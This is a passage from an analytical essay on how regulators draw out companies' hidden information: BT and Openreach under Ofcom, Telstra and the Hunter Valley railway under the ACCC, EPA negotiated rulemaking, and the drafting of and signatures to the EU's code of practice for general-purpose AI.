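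Service quality was more disappointing. Ofcom concluded in 2016 that service had too often been "equivalently poor for all providers". It had expected BT's retail arm to demand good service from Openreach and so secure it for everyone. But Openreach faced little competition, so it could save money by doing less for all its customers. In 2014 it changed the promised date for over 70 per cent of Ethernet orders, more than three times per order on average. BT replied that its performance had stayed flat or improved slightly over ten years.

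Ofcom resorted to minimum standards for repairs and installations in 2014, after which repairs improved. These standards are easy to check. In 2016/17, for example, Openreach could let no more than 3 per cent of Ethernet orders take longer than 159 working days. Ofcom found that 3.18 per cent took longer, but imposed no fine because Openreach had missed the standard narrowly and service had improved overall. Ofcom acknowledged in its 2016 review that a company may aim only to meet such targets and neglect whatever they leave out.

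### What Ofcom still could not see

In ten years the Equality of Access Board found that BT had committed 59 non-trivial breaches of the undertakings. Ofcom had expected the number to fall steadily, but it did not. The breaches are the clearest example of information Ofcom gained through the undertakings, because the board had access inside BT that outsiders lacked. But the total is hard to interpret, since a board that looks harder will find more breaches. Several rivals still doubted that the board could detect discrimination. One of their complaints was that Openreach favoured BT's requests for new products, but Ofcom found no significant difference in how often Openreach accepted requests from BT and from others, or in how long it took to complete them.

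Decisions about the future of the network were harder to police. A rival could compare its service with the one BT's retail arm received, but it had no such comparison to make if BT decided against building the network it wanted. Openreach could approve investments of less than £75 million, while the BT group board decided on larger ones. In January 2015 BT announced the technology and planned reach of its next generation of broadband before consulting the wider industry.

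In 2005 BT was planning to rebuild its core network, the high-capacity links across the country, and its undertakings included rules written around that plan. BT promised not to launch retail services on the new network until a wholesale version was available to rivals. Its plans later changed, and it put most of its strategic investment into the local lines that connect homes and offices. Ofcom thought the same principles should have applied there, but to some extent BT had not followed them.

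BT's costs also remained partly hidden. BT can assign a cost shared by two services to either one in its accounts, and assigning more of it to a service with regulated prices may raise those prices. In 2013 BT changed its accounting rules in a way that moved costs from a market Ofcom had just reviewed to one it was still reviewing. Ofcom later found errors and unsuitable rules in BT's accounts, and almost all of them put too much cost on regulated services, whereas honest mistakes would be more likely to fall on both sides.

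BT disputed much of the criticism. It said the market had worked well, it had committed no significant breaches of equivalence, and Openreach's share of the group's investment had grown. It also argued that its regulatory accounts were the most detailed and transparent in the world, and that Ofcom had the power to decide how BT allocated costs. Virgin Media, which had its own cable network, was not aware of any discrimination. Ofcom nevertheless concluded that BT still had the ability and the incentive to favour its retail business in some respects.

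### The 2017 fine for late installations

Ofcom separately imposed rules on BT because of its market power. One required it to install Ethernet lines, which carry data for businesses and mobile networks, within 30 working days. For each day it was late, up to 60 days, it owed the customer a month's rent for the line. The contract let Openreach extend the deadline in certain circumstances by treating the customer as having agreed ("deemed consent").

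Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision under Section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2017) found that in 2013 and 2014 BT had systematically extended deadlines retrospectively, sometimes after completing the order, to reduce the compensation it owed for late delivery. For example, if a line that cost £300 a month was 20 days late, Openreach would owe £6,000, a month's charge for each day. If it then decided that the customer had consented to 15 more days, it would owe only £1,500.

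Ofcom discovered the breach because Vodafone, a large customer, complained in August 2015 about BT's use of deemed consent. While resolving that dispute, Ofcom noticed other problems and opened its own investigation in November, checking a representative sample from 8,600 orders. It also found that BT had broken the rules on responding to three of Ofcom's formal requests for information, so even a legal duty to answer had not ensured that the regulator got what it needed.

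Equivalence would have done little to expose this practice. If Openreach underpaid another part of BT, the group lost nothing, so BT's retail arm had less reason to object than an outside customer did. Vodafone could check the dates on its own orders and stood to recover money. Even so, the complaint came more than two and a half years after the practice began.

Ofcom fined BT £42 million, reduced by 30 per cent from a proposed £60 million because BT admitted liability and settled. Silicon UK's *Ofcom Fines BT £42m For Breaching Ethernet Contract Commitments* reports that BT also set aside £300 million to compensate customers. If BT had withheld roughly that amount, doing so would have cost it £42 million if Ofcom caught it and gained it £300 million if not. A company considering only these sums would expect to profit unless the chance of being caught was above 88 per cent (300/342). The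 damage to BT's reputation and to its case against a break-up made the real penalty larger.

BT (2017) told investors that it had paid £87 million for late Ethernet lines over four years. It added that Openreach had since changed fundamentally, with an independent chairman and a majority-independent board.

### From a separate division to a separate company

By then Ofcom had decided the undertakings were not enough. In its 2016 review, it ranked eight degrees of separation, from separate accounts to separate ownership, and placed the existing arrangement fifth. Ofcom wanted at least a more independent Openreach and kept open the option of a full break-up.

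In July 2016, BT proposed its own reorganisation, which would let other companies make confidential proposals to share the cost and risk of major investments with Openreach. This partly answered the complaint that rivals had no influence over new networks. The Week's *BT faces £342m bill over Openreach delays* reports that BT opposed going further, saying that formally separating Openreach would force it to put more money into a pension fund with a deficit of almost £10 billion, and that parts of Ofcom's plan would breach company law.

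In March 2017 BT committed to making Openreach a distinct company with its own staff, management and strategy, though BT would still own it. In *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017), Ofcom accepted that this dealt with its concerns and agreed to release BT from the 2005 undertakings. In both negotiations, BT made its main concessions when Ofcom was openly considering a remedy that BT liked much less.

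Full-fibre networks, which replace the copper wire all the way to the building, reached about 2 per cent of British premises at the end of 2015. By March 2026 they had reached nearly eight in ten homes and offices, according to SeenIt's *Ofcom updates Openreach’s full fibre network obligations*. Ofcom's Natalie Black credited rules from five years earlier that encouraged companies to build competing networks. Openreach's independence may also have helped, but the timing alone does not show how much.

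The 2005 undertakings fell short of Ofcom's own standard of equal access, but there is little sign that BT captured Ofcom. Ofcom said openly at the time that the undertakings would not fully resolve the conflict between Openreach's interests and those of BT Group, and that a break-up would be disproportionate because customers gained something from an integrated BT. It later tightened the rules and fined the company. The 2005 compromise may simply have been too generous to BT.

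### Telstra's rejected offers

Australia gave its main telecom company, Telstra, more freedom to propose its own terms. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) could "declare" a service, which required its owner to let rivals use it. Rivals then tried to agree terms with Telstra. If they failed, the ACCC could arbitrate, as it did when Telstra and a smaller company, Agile, disagreed over the price of unbundled lines (ACCC 2010). Telstra could also submit an undertaking with standard terms, which the ACCC could accept only if they were reasonable.

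The ACCC rejected every undertaking that Telstra submitted in the early years of this system. In August 1999, as Scoop reported, it rejected Telstra's terms for connecting to the company's mobile networks. Apart from price, the terms were the same as those in Telstra's undertaking for its fixed network, which the ACCC also rejected.

The dispute over unbundled lines lasted longer. Telstra submitted an undertaking on their price in 2004 and another in 2008. The ACCC rejected the second on 28 April 2009 (ACCC, *Telstra*, 2009). That undertaking would have let Telstra charge rivals $30 a month for each metropolitan line, according to the blog post *Australia* (2009). The rejection came almost five years after Telstra's first attempt, according to Caulfield (2009) in *ACCC Nixes Telstra Bid To Set Network Access Fee*.

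Telstra had meanwhile gone to court, arguing that the access rules infringed its property rights, but it lost in March 2008. The court held that Telstra's ownership of the network had always been subject to its competitors' right to use it, as techpartner.news' *ACCC pleased with Telstra court ruling* (2008) reported.

Telstra had little to lose by proposing too high a price. If the ACCC accepted it, Telstra would gain from every line it rented out. If the ACCC refused, the parties would go back to negotiating and arbitrating one dispute at a time, and Telstra would still own the network. A rival that expected arbitration to produce a lower price had no reason to accept Telstra's. In Britain, by contrast, BT faced an inquiry that could have broken it up.

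The ACCC also learned little about Telstra's costs from the undertakings. A company with low costs and one with high costs would both want $30 a month, so the ACCC could not tell from the request which kind Telstra was. To decide whether $30 was reasonable, it had to form its own view of what the service should cost. That involved much of the work of setting a price, but the ACCC could not set one for everybody.

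### Letting the regulator set the terms

A 2010 change in Australian law let the ACCC set prices and other terms for all of a service's users at once, through an access determination. Companies could still make their own deals. If they did not, the ACCC's terms applied, as ICT Career's *ACCC finalises Telstra's wholesale ADSL pricing* explains. Both sides therefore knew what would happen if they failed to agree, much as Canadian pipeline companies and their customers did under the return formula. By 2021, determinations covered seven services on Telstra's copper network, according to ACCC (2021).

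The ACCC could also collect evidence from the whole industry before deciding. In its inquiry into wholesale broadband, it published draft prices in March 2013 and lowered them after receiving newer information about how much customers used the service. The ACCC needed this information to set the price, and got it without having to accept an offer from Telstra.

Disputes continued, but they no longer left the price undecided. The ACCC later cut Telstra's prices for the seven services by 9.4 per cent, according to iTnews' *Telstra ordered to drop wholesale prices by 9.4 percent*. Customers were moving to a new national broadband network, leaving fewer to share the cost of the copper one, and Telstra said the lower prices would make it lose money. The ACCC replied that the companies still renting copper lines had not caused this problem and should not pay for it. Telstra challenged the pricing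 in court, and Technology Decisions' *Telstra loses fixed access pricing court challenge* reports that the court rejected all of its arguments.

Undertakings returned with the new network. Its state-owned owner, NBN Co, sells only to retailers and so has no retail arm to favour, but it is still a monopoly in most places. In May 2023 the ACCC proposed to reject changes to NBN Co's undertaking, partly because the revenue rules planned from July 2032 would not encourage the company to be efficient. The Market Online quoted commissioner Anna Brakey as saying that the ACCC "can only decide to accept or reject" the changes. NBN Co submitted a revised version, which the ACCC accepted that October. The power to reject was more useful here than it had been with Telstra, because NBN Co could use the ACCC's published objections as a guide to what the regulator would accept.

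### Coal producers and the Hunter Valley railway

The ACCC had more success with an undertaking for the Hunter Valley railway, which carries coal to port in New South Wales. The federally owned Australian Rail Track Corporation (ARTC) runs the track under a 60-year lease from the state. *The Hunter Valley Access Undertaking* (Bordignon and Littlechild, 2012) describes how the ACCC encouraged ARTC and its customers, mainly coal producers, to work out the details together.

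The talks began in 2009. *ACCC accepts ARTC rail proposal* (Game-Lopata, 2011) reports that the ACCC's consultations included coal companies, other users of the line, train operators and port operators. At the final stage, ARTC and its users settled their remaining differences and put an agreed undertaking to the ACCC, which accepted it in June 2011.

The users agreed to the higher rate of return ARTC had asked for in exchange for a shorter undertaking and other terms they wanted. On track worth $1 billion, for example, an extra half percentage point of return would cost users $5 million a year. By agreeing to pay more, they showed they valued the other terms at least as much as the extra cost. The ACCC could have estimated a reasonable return by itself, but it would have had trouble working out what a shorter agreement was worth to a coal company.

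Bordignon and Littlechild compare the deal with what the ACCC would probably have accepted without it. Either side could have left the remaining disagreements to the ACCC, so both seem to have preferred the deal.

Several conditions made this bargain easier than Telstra's. ARTC provides track but does not run trains, so it had no business that would gain from treating a customer badly. The coal producers were also large companies that could judge the terms and would pay the higher charges. They had less reason to protect smaller users of the line, such as those carrying other goods, so the ACCC still had to check the agreement on behalf of those users.

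The shorter, five-year term gave the parties an earlier chance to change the arrangement. According to the ACCC, however, extensions kept the undertaking in force until the end of 2021.

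## Rules negotiated by committee at US agencies

In the Hunter Valley, the track owner and the coal producers bargained mainly over what one side would pay the other. US federal agencies have used negotiation to write rules about conduct, such as how chemical plants must check for leaks and what schools must do about asbestos. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency forms a committee of companies, environmental groups, state officials and others the planned rule would affect. The committee tries to agree on a draft before the agency formally proposes the rule.

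An agency normally drafts a rule, invites comments from anyone and then issues a final version. In 1982 the lawyer Philip Harter argued for negotiating rules instead, in a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advised agencies on procedure. Freeman and Langbein (2000) explain in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* that supporters of negotiation thought the usual process encouraged people to take extreme positions, submit large amounts of irrelevant evidence and use information defensively. Supporters thought face-to-face talks would make each side decide what mattered most to it and let the two sides learn from each other.

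### How a committee writes a rule

Congress endorsed the method in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) describes the procedure. The agency first decides whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests that are likely to agree in time. It then publishes a list of proposed members, and anyone left off has 30 days to apply for a seat. The committee normally has at most 25 members, including someone from the agency. It meets in public, often with a neutral mediator. Everyone must agree to the draft unless the members unanimously choose a looser standard.

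The agency usually proposes the agreed draft as its own and then takes public comments as it would on any other rule. It can still change the text, and courts give the final rule no extra deference. If the talks fail, the agency writes the rule alone.

The Grand Canyon talks of 1991 show how this fallback can help. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed that a nearby coal-fired power station cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90 per cent, averaged over three hours. Neither side liked the EPA's proposal, so both had a reason to negotiate. They agreed on 90 per cent averaged over a year, which cut total emissions by more than the EPA had proposed but let the station emit more on some days if it made up for it on others. The EPA adopted the deal. The talks took place outside the 1990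 act, and because the EPA had already published its proposal, the parties knew more about their fallback than most committees did.

Agencies seldom used the formal procedure. By the end of 1996 they had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings, finished 35 and abandoned 13. The finished rules made up less than 0.1 per cent of the final rules federal agencies had issued since 1983.

### Time and lawsuits

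Supporters promised Congress that negotiation would produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. Coglianese tested both claims on the EPA's 12 completed negotiated rules. They took an average of 1,013 days from the announcement of the committee to the final rule. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had found an average of 1,108 days for the EPA's more substantial rules in general, so negotiation appeared to be about three months faster. Even that difference could come from the choice of start date, since an agency prepares for months before it announces a committee. The difference disappeared when Coglianese added three unfinished negotiations and assumed they would end in December 1996.

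The claim about lawsuits relied on a widely repeated figure that opponents challenged 80 per cent of EPA rules in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. By his own count, opponents challenged 26 per cent of EPA rules issued between 1987 and 1991, and 35 per cent of significant rules under two major environmental laws between 1980 and 1991. They challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, or 50 per cent.

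Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35 per cent chance of being challenged in court, six or more would be challenged about one time in five by luck alone. But the figures also do not support the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits.

Harter replied that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. By Harter's count, negotiation cut the time by about 32 per cent. A single case can change the result a great deal. The EPA's rule protecting farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528 days, and one party walked out of the talks. The other 11 rules on Coglianese's list took about 876 days on average, which is 21 per cent below the general average. Leaving out such cases makes sense for measuring how fast a successful committee works, but an agency deciding whether to negotiate has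 to allow for the risk that the talks will fail.

Harter also argued that none of the challenged rules matched what the committee had agreed, so the lawsuits were not evidence against negotiation. At least one case seems to contradict him. The committee on wood furniture coatings agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern", and three chemical trade associations that had no seats on the committee sued over that list.

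### What participants said they learned

How long a rule takes and whether it is challenged in court are poor measures of whether negotiation gives a regulator better information. Kerwin and Laura Langbein came closer to measuring this by interviewing 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations. They then asked the same questions of about 50 participants in six conventional EPA rulemakings, chosen to match the negotiated ones in date, subject, complexity and degree of conflict. The table gives some of the results Freeman and Langbein report.

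| Participants' answers | Negotiated rules | Conventional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learned about the technology, the issue or other parties' positions | 62% | 17% |
| Learned nothing new | 0% | Nearly 20% |
| Said the rulemaking left some issues unresolved | 14% | 30% |
| Said some party had disproportionate influence | 48% | 44% |
| Complaints that concerned money, time or aggravation | 30% | 9% |

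Participants in the negotiations named each other as a source of learning almost four times as often as they named the EPA. They were also more satisfied than participants in conventional rulemaking, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each person's organisation gained from the rule. Participants from outside the EPA spent similar amounts of money and staff time in both processes, but those in negotiations used nearly twice as large a share of their available resources.

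The samples were not perfectly comparable. Only six of the 101 people interviewed about negotiations came from a committee that had failed, and the researchers dropped the farmworker case because they had trouble finding participants. Negotiated rules also dealt more often with how companies should comply, and conventional rules with how strict the standard should be. The learning figures may therefore apply less to negotiations over a limit itself, where companies have more reason to mislead.

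### What interviews can show about hidden information

Participants can say whether they heard something new, but not how much a company withheld. An environmental group might have learned something the EPA already knew, and a company can teach everyone a great deal about its technology while still exaggerating the cost of a safeguard. To detect withholding or exaggeration, a researcher would have to compare what the company said in the talks with the company's records or its later spending, as Ofgem did with the networks' forecasts.

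The interviews do contain some evidence of withholding. When participants said that important information had been missing, they gave three main reasons:

- Someone knew it but did not share it (31 per cent).
- It was too expensive to obtain (23 per cent).
- It was not available (20 per cent).

In the participants' view, negotiation had thus failed to reveal some of the hidden information. Without legal powers like those of Florida's Public Counsel, a committee had to rely largely on what its members chose to share.

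The agency could keep quiet too. An EPA official told Coglianese that during talks about leaks from chemical equipment, he had noticed the industry was overlooking a problem with compressors. The companies later raised it in a court challenge, and the EPA changed the rule.

Even a company willing to inform the regulator may not want its competitors to have the same information. The EPA negotiated a rule on cleaner petrol that gave each refiner its own baseline, and the final version said the agency would publish them. Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association with a seat on the committee, went to court within ten days. The EPA agreed to publish only part of the information and to consider refiners' confidentiality claims under its usual rules.

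### A rule to collect missing data

In some negotiations, the agency needed data that nobody had yet collected. In 1992 the EPA announced a committee on disinfection by-products, the chemicals that can form when disinfectants react with other substances in drinking water. These by-products may be harmful, but weak disinfection leaves microbes in the water. The negotiations led to two proposed rules on treatment and by-products. The EPA needed more data before it could finalize them, so the negotiations also produced a third rule that required water suppliers to monitor their water and report the results.

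The third rule let the EPA collect data from the suppliers' own systems, but the parties still disagreed about how to do it. The final version came out in May 1996, and the American Water Works Association, which had been on the committee, sued the next month. It said the EPA had added a testing procedure that was statistically unreliable and had not appeared in the proposed rule. A committee of the EPA's scientific advisers met to examine the procedure, and the association dropped its case that November to continue the discussion outside court.

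This rule shows what negotiation can achieve when the firms lack information too, but also how slow it can be. The two rules that would limit contamination were still pending when Coglianese published his study, more than four years after the EPA announced the committee. The EPA also could not tell whether a supplier that supported more monitoring expected reassuring data or simply wanted a delay.

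### Who could afford a seat

In the interviews, large companies reported spending an average of $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, compared with $2,260 for state governments. Environmental groups also reported among the lowest spending. The sample was too small for these differences to be statistically significant. But environmental groups said that a negotiation took about half of their available resources, while the average participant put the figure at 26 per cent. The EPA gave some participants money, though only 13 per cent said they had received any.

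Smaller groups had trouble participating effectively as well as paying to take part. No environmental representative reported having all the information they needed, while business representatives reported having it in 70 per cent of their answers. About 41 per cent of environmental representatives thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8 per cent of those from general business. Some of the smaller groups joined because they feared that staying away would damage their interests, even though they might have preferred an ordinary rulemaking.

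Freeman and Langbein point out that smaller groups had similar disadvantages in conventional rulemaking and conclude that negotiation did not increase the risk of capture. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found more cautiously that negotiated rules might have more unequal outcomes than conventional ones. Neither comparison meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because participants' impressions of influence do not show what the public interest required or whether a rule departed from it.

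A negotiated rule could also impose obligations on people who had no seat on the committee. Nobody on the petrol committee represented tanker companies, but the rule made them liable if the fuel they carried for refiners did not meet the standard. The tanker companies' trade association sued, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule.

### What companies put in public comments

Submitting a public comment takes far fewer resources than serving on a committee, and anyone can do it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence people submit in public comments about AI. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies, and used AI models to find and classify the sources each comment cited.

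Comments from businesses cited less evidence than those from any other kind of organisation. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Organisations in every group commonly cited their own work, but 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

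Tran and colleagues see little support here for the fear that companies use comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical material. The result is weaker evidence about whether companies reveal private information, because citations usually point to published work and private information may have no source to cite. A company that disclosed valuable test results in plain text could therefore look the same in their figures as one that made unsupported assertions. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments, which is where a company might put its own data.

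Public comment also gives others less chance than a committee does to test a company's claims. An agency can compare a company's estimate of a safeguard's cost with other comments, but the company does not have to defend the estimate in front of its critics. On a committee, an environmental group or a competitor can ask how the company reached the estimate and raise the matter again at the next meeting. This works only if a member knows enough to ask, and in the EPA negotiations the environmental groups were the members most likely to say they needed more technical information.

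## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union (EU) used a looser method for AI than US agencies, which can turn a committee's draft into a binding regulation. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes broad duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code describes one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from about 1,000 participants, including the companies it was written for.

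### What the AI Act leaves open

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Act requires every developer of such a model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". These developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

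The Act does not settle which dangers a developer must test for, whether outsiders must do any of the testing, or how many days count as undue delay. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, blames technology companies for lobbying against binding duties for these models. It says negotiators weakened most of those duties in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important protections to a code. Another reason is that technical standards normally supply this kind of detail, and none existed yet. The Act therefore lets developers rely on a code until the EU publishes a standard.

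The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive, was responsible for organising the code. According to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025), the Commission could write common rules itself if no code was finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The Commission could also give an approved code "general validity" across the EU. The AI Act does not define this phrase, but Kutterer and Karathanasis suggest that this status could make the code binding on every developer, much as German law can extend a collective labour agreement to a whole industry.

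The Commission could use either power but did not have to, so the fallback was less predictable than the formula for Canadian pipelines. The Commission also had its own reason to want a code, because the duties would apply from 2 August 2025 regardless, and without a code it would have had to explain them alone.

### Who was in the room

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, ran four working groups. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. More than 1,000 people and groups expressed interest in taking part, and Corporate Europe Observatory says nearly 400 organisations were approached.

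Companies that build general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. By the same account, fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and the group's sources said they never received the minutes, despite a promise to share them.

At the larger meetings, participants typed questions into an app and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could speak only if they had a slot, and some had to apply for one before they had seen the document. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants, did not get one, and wrote down the names she saw on the screen to find allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one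 participant, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. Separate workshops could also have encouraged companies to say things they would not say in front of critics. But the separation was a serious drawback in a process meant to draw out what companies know, because the organisations most likely to challenge a developer's claims did not hear them, as they would have on an American rulemaking committee.

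### Three safety provisions from draft to final text

The table compares three provisions across the drafts. The final wording comes from the copy of the Safety and Security chapter posted online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

| Provision | First two drafts | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers that every developer must assess | Included large-scale discrimination | Discrimination moved to an optional list | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus any others the developer finds to be systemic |
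| Outside evaluation | Independent experts to assess the model, including before release | Required before release unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or no qualified evaluator can be found |
| Reporting | Performance indicators attached to the commitments | No indicators, but sharper reporting commitments | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on the harm |

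The change to the list of risks has the clearest origin. Google and Microsoft both told EU governments, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. Under that draft, developers had to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

That last condition comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk and gives the companies' position some legal support. Much weaker models can also discriminate, so the risk is arguably not specific to the most capable ones. But the Act's introduction mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it describes systemic risks. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

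The final text restored part of the duty by requiring developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. When enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms developers must address, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The developer still makes the first judgement about whether its model poses such a threat.

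A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also resisted outside evaluation, though much less than they resisted the copyright rules. Their general argument was that the code went beyond the Act, and on outside evaluation they were partly right, because the Act's introduction allows either internal or independent external testing. The best reason to require external testing anyway is that the AI Office cannot see how hard a company's own staff tried to find a problem.

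The code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, but with two exceptions that both depend on information the developer controls. The first applies when a new model is as safe as an older one, which is much of what an evaluator would want to find out. The second applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It is harder to abuse because the developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

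The reporting provision became more specific. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that performance indicators were not expected in the final code, and presented the revised reporting commitments as a replacement. Corporate Europe Observatory does not attribute this change to lobbying. Deadlines are easy to check once an incident is public, but indicators might have let the AI Office compare developers that had not yet had an incident.

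### The charge of capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture starts with what the public interest required. For discrimination, the Act's introduction is a reasonable standard of the public interest, since elected legislators approved it. The third draft moved away from it and towards what Google and Microsoft wanted. The copyright chapter moved the same way. For example, a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other companies' datasets became a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about them.

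The companies clearly wanted these changes, and the order of events fits the charge that their pressure weakened the code. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025, and in February Meta said it would not sign. A week after criticism from both companies, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The weaker draft followed in March. The US government's letter calling the code too burdensome cannot explain that draft, because press reports of the letter date from the end of April.

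However, the chairs might have made the same changes because they found the legal argument convincing. The minutes of the developers' workshops could help settle this, but the participants never saw them. For discrimination, the evidence therefore meets the first two parts of the test but only makes the third plausible.

Corporate Europe Observatory also found that the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had business ties to the developers. The lead firm, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the code. But the consultants mainly prepared meetings and summarised comments. Their ties created an opportunity for bias, though nobody has pointed to a provision that changed as a result.

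In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) allege that a few American companies had private meetings with the Commission and sole access to the latest text during the last months of drafting. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. They say some officials had come to judge success by whether the companies signed, so companies could threaten not to sign unless the text was weakened. A civil society representative similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

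This explanation fits the economics of bargaining, in which the side that needs an agreement more gives up more. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was using less bargaining power than it had, because it could adopt the code without the companies' consent. But the list of named dangers did not get shorter between the third draft and the final text, so the private access does not seem to have led to a further concession on that provision at least.

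The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's questions before publication. On its page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission attributes the text to independent experts and a process open to many interests. It adds that the AI Board, which represents the member states, also found the code adequate. In a statement with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

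The companies complained that the code was too strict. Google said that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft warned that it would hold back innovation. Each side had reason to complain whatever the chairs wrote, so criticism from both does not show that the chairs found the right balance. If there was capture, it was weak, because even the harshest critics wanted a stronger code rather than none.

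### The choice to sign

Developers can comply with the Act in two ways. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out most of the terms.

| | Developer signs | Developer does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office checks | Whether the developer follows the code | Whether the developer's own methods satisfy the Act |
| What the developer has to explain | How it carries out the code's measures | Why its methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code |
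| Further requests | Fewer, because the AI Office already knows the measures | Possibly more, including requests for access to the model |
| If the Commission fines the developer | It takes the commitments into account | The same maximum applies |

Whether a developer signs the code could indicate how careful it is, even though the code was not designed as a menu in the economists' sense. Suppose that following the code would cost a careful developer €5 million, because it already does most of what the code requires, and a careless one €30 million. If either could instead satisfy the AI Office in some other way for €15 million, the careful developer would sign and the careless one would not.

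This works only if the AI Office checks both the developers that have signed the code and those that have not. A careless developer could also sign the code and then ignore it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could lose €300 million. Signing and ignoring the code would cost that developer more than €15 million on average only if the chance of a maximum fine was above 5 per cent. If the AI Office seldom questioned developers that had not signed, staying out might cost almost nothing, and even the careful developer would have little reason to sign.

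Signing the code in 2025 committed a company to very little. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties applied from 2 August 2025, but that the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until a year later. The AI Office also said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office updates the code, they can choose whether to sign the new version.

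Observers disagreed about whether signing the code would bring more or less scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Kutterer and Karathanasis worried that some developers would not sign because those developers expected the AI Office to scrutinize companies that had broken their promises first.

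### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A company's signature on the full code is weak evidence of how safe that company is. Developers with very different safety practices signed in full, and the safety chapter matters only to the few that build the most capable models, so signing it placed almost no burden on smaller companies.

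xAI's partial signature is more informative because the code's three separate chapters let the company show which parts it objected to. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision. xAI said at the time that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It must still comply with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements by other means.

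Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. It announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the code, months before the final text existed, so its decision cannot have depended much on that text. When it confirmed the decision in July, it cited legal uncertainty and measures beyond the scope of the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that American companies were also using refusal to show support for their own government, which opposed EU regulation of technology. A company can therefore turn down the code for reasons unrelated to its costs or its safety record, which makes the menu less useful for sorting developers.

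Google signed but warned that some requirements might expose trade secrets, an objection similar to Texaco's over the American petrol rule.

### What the EU learned about the Hugging Face breach

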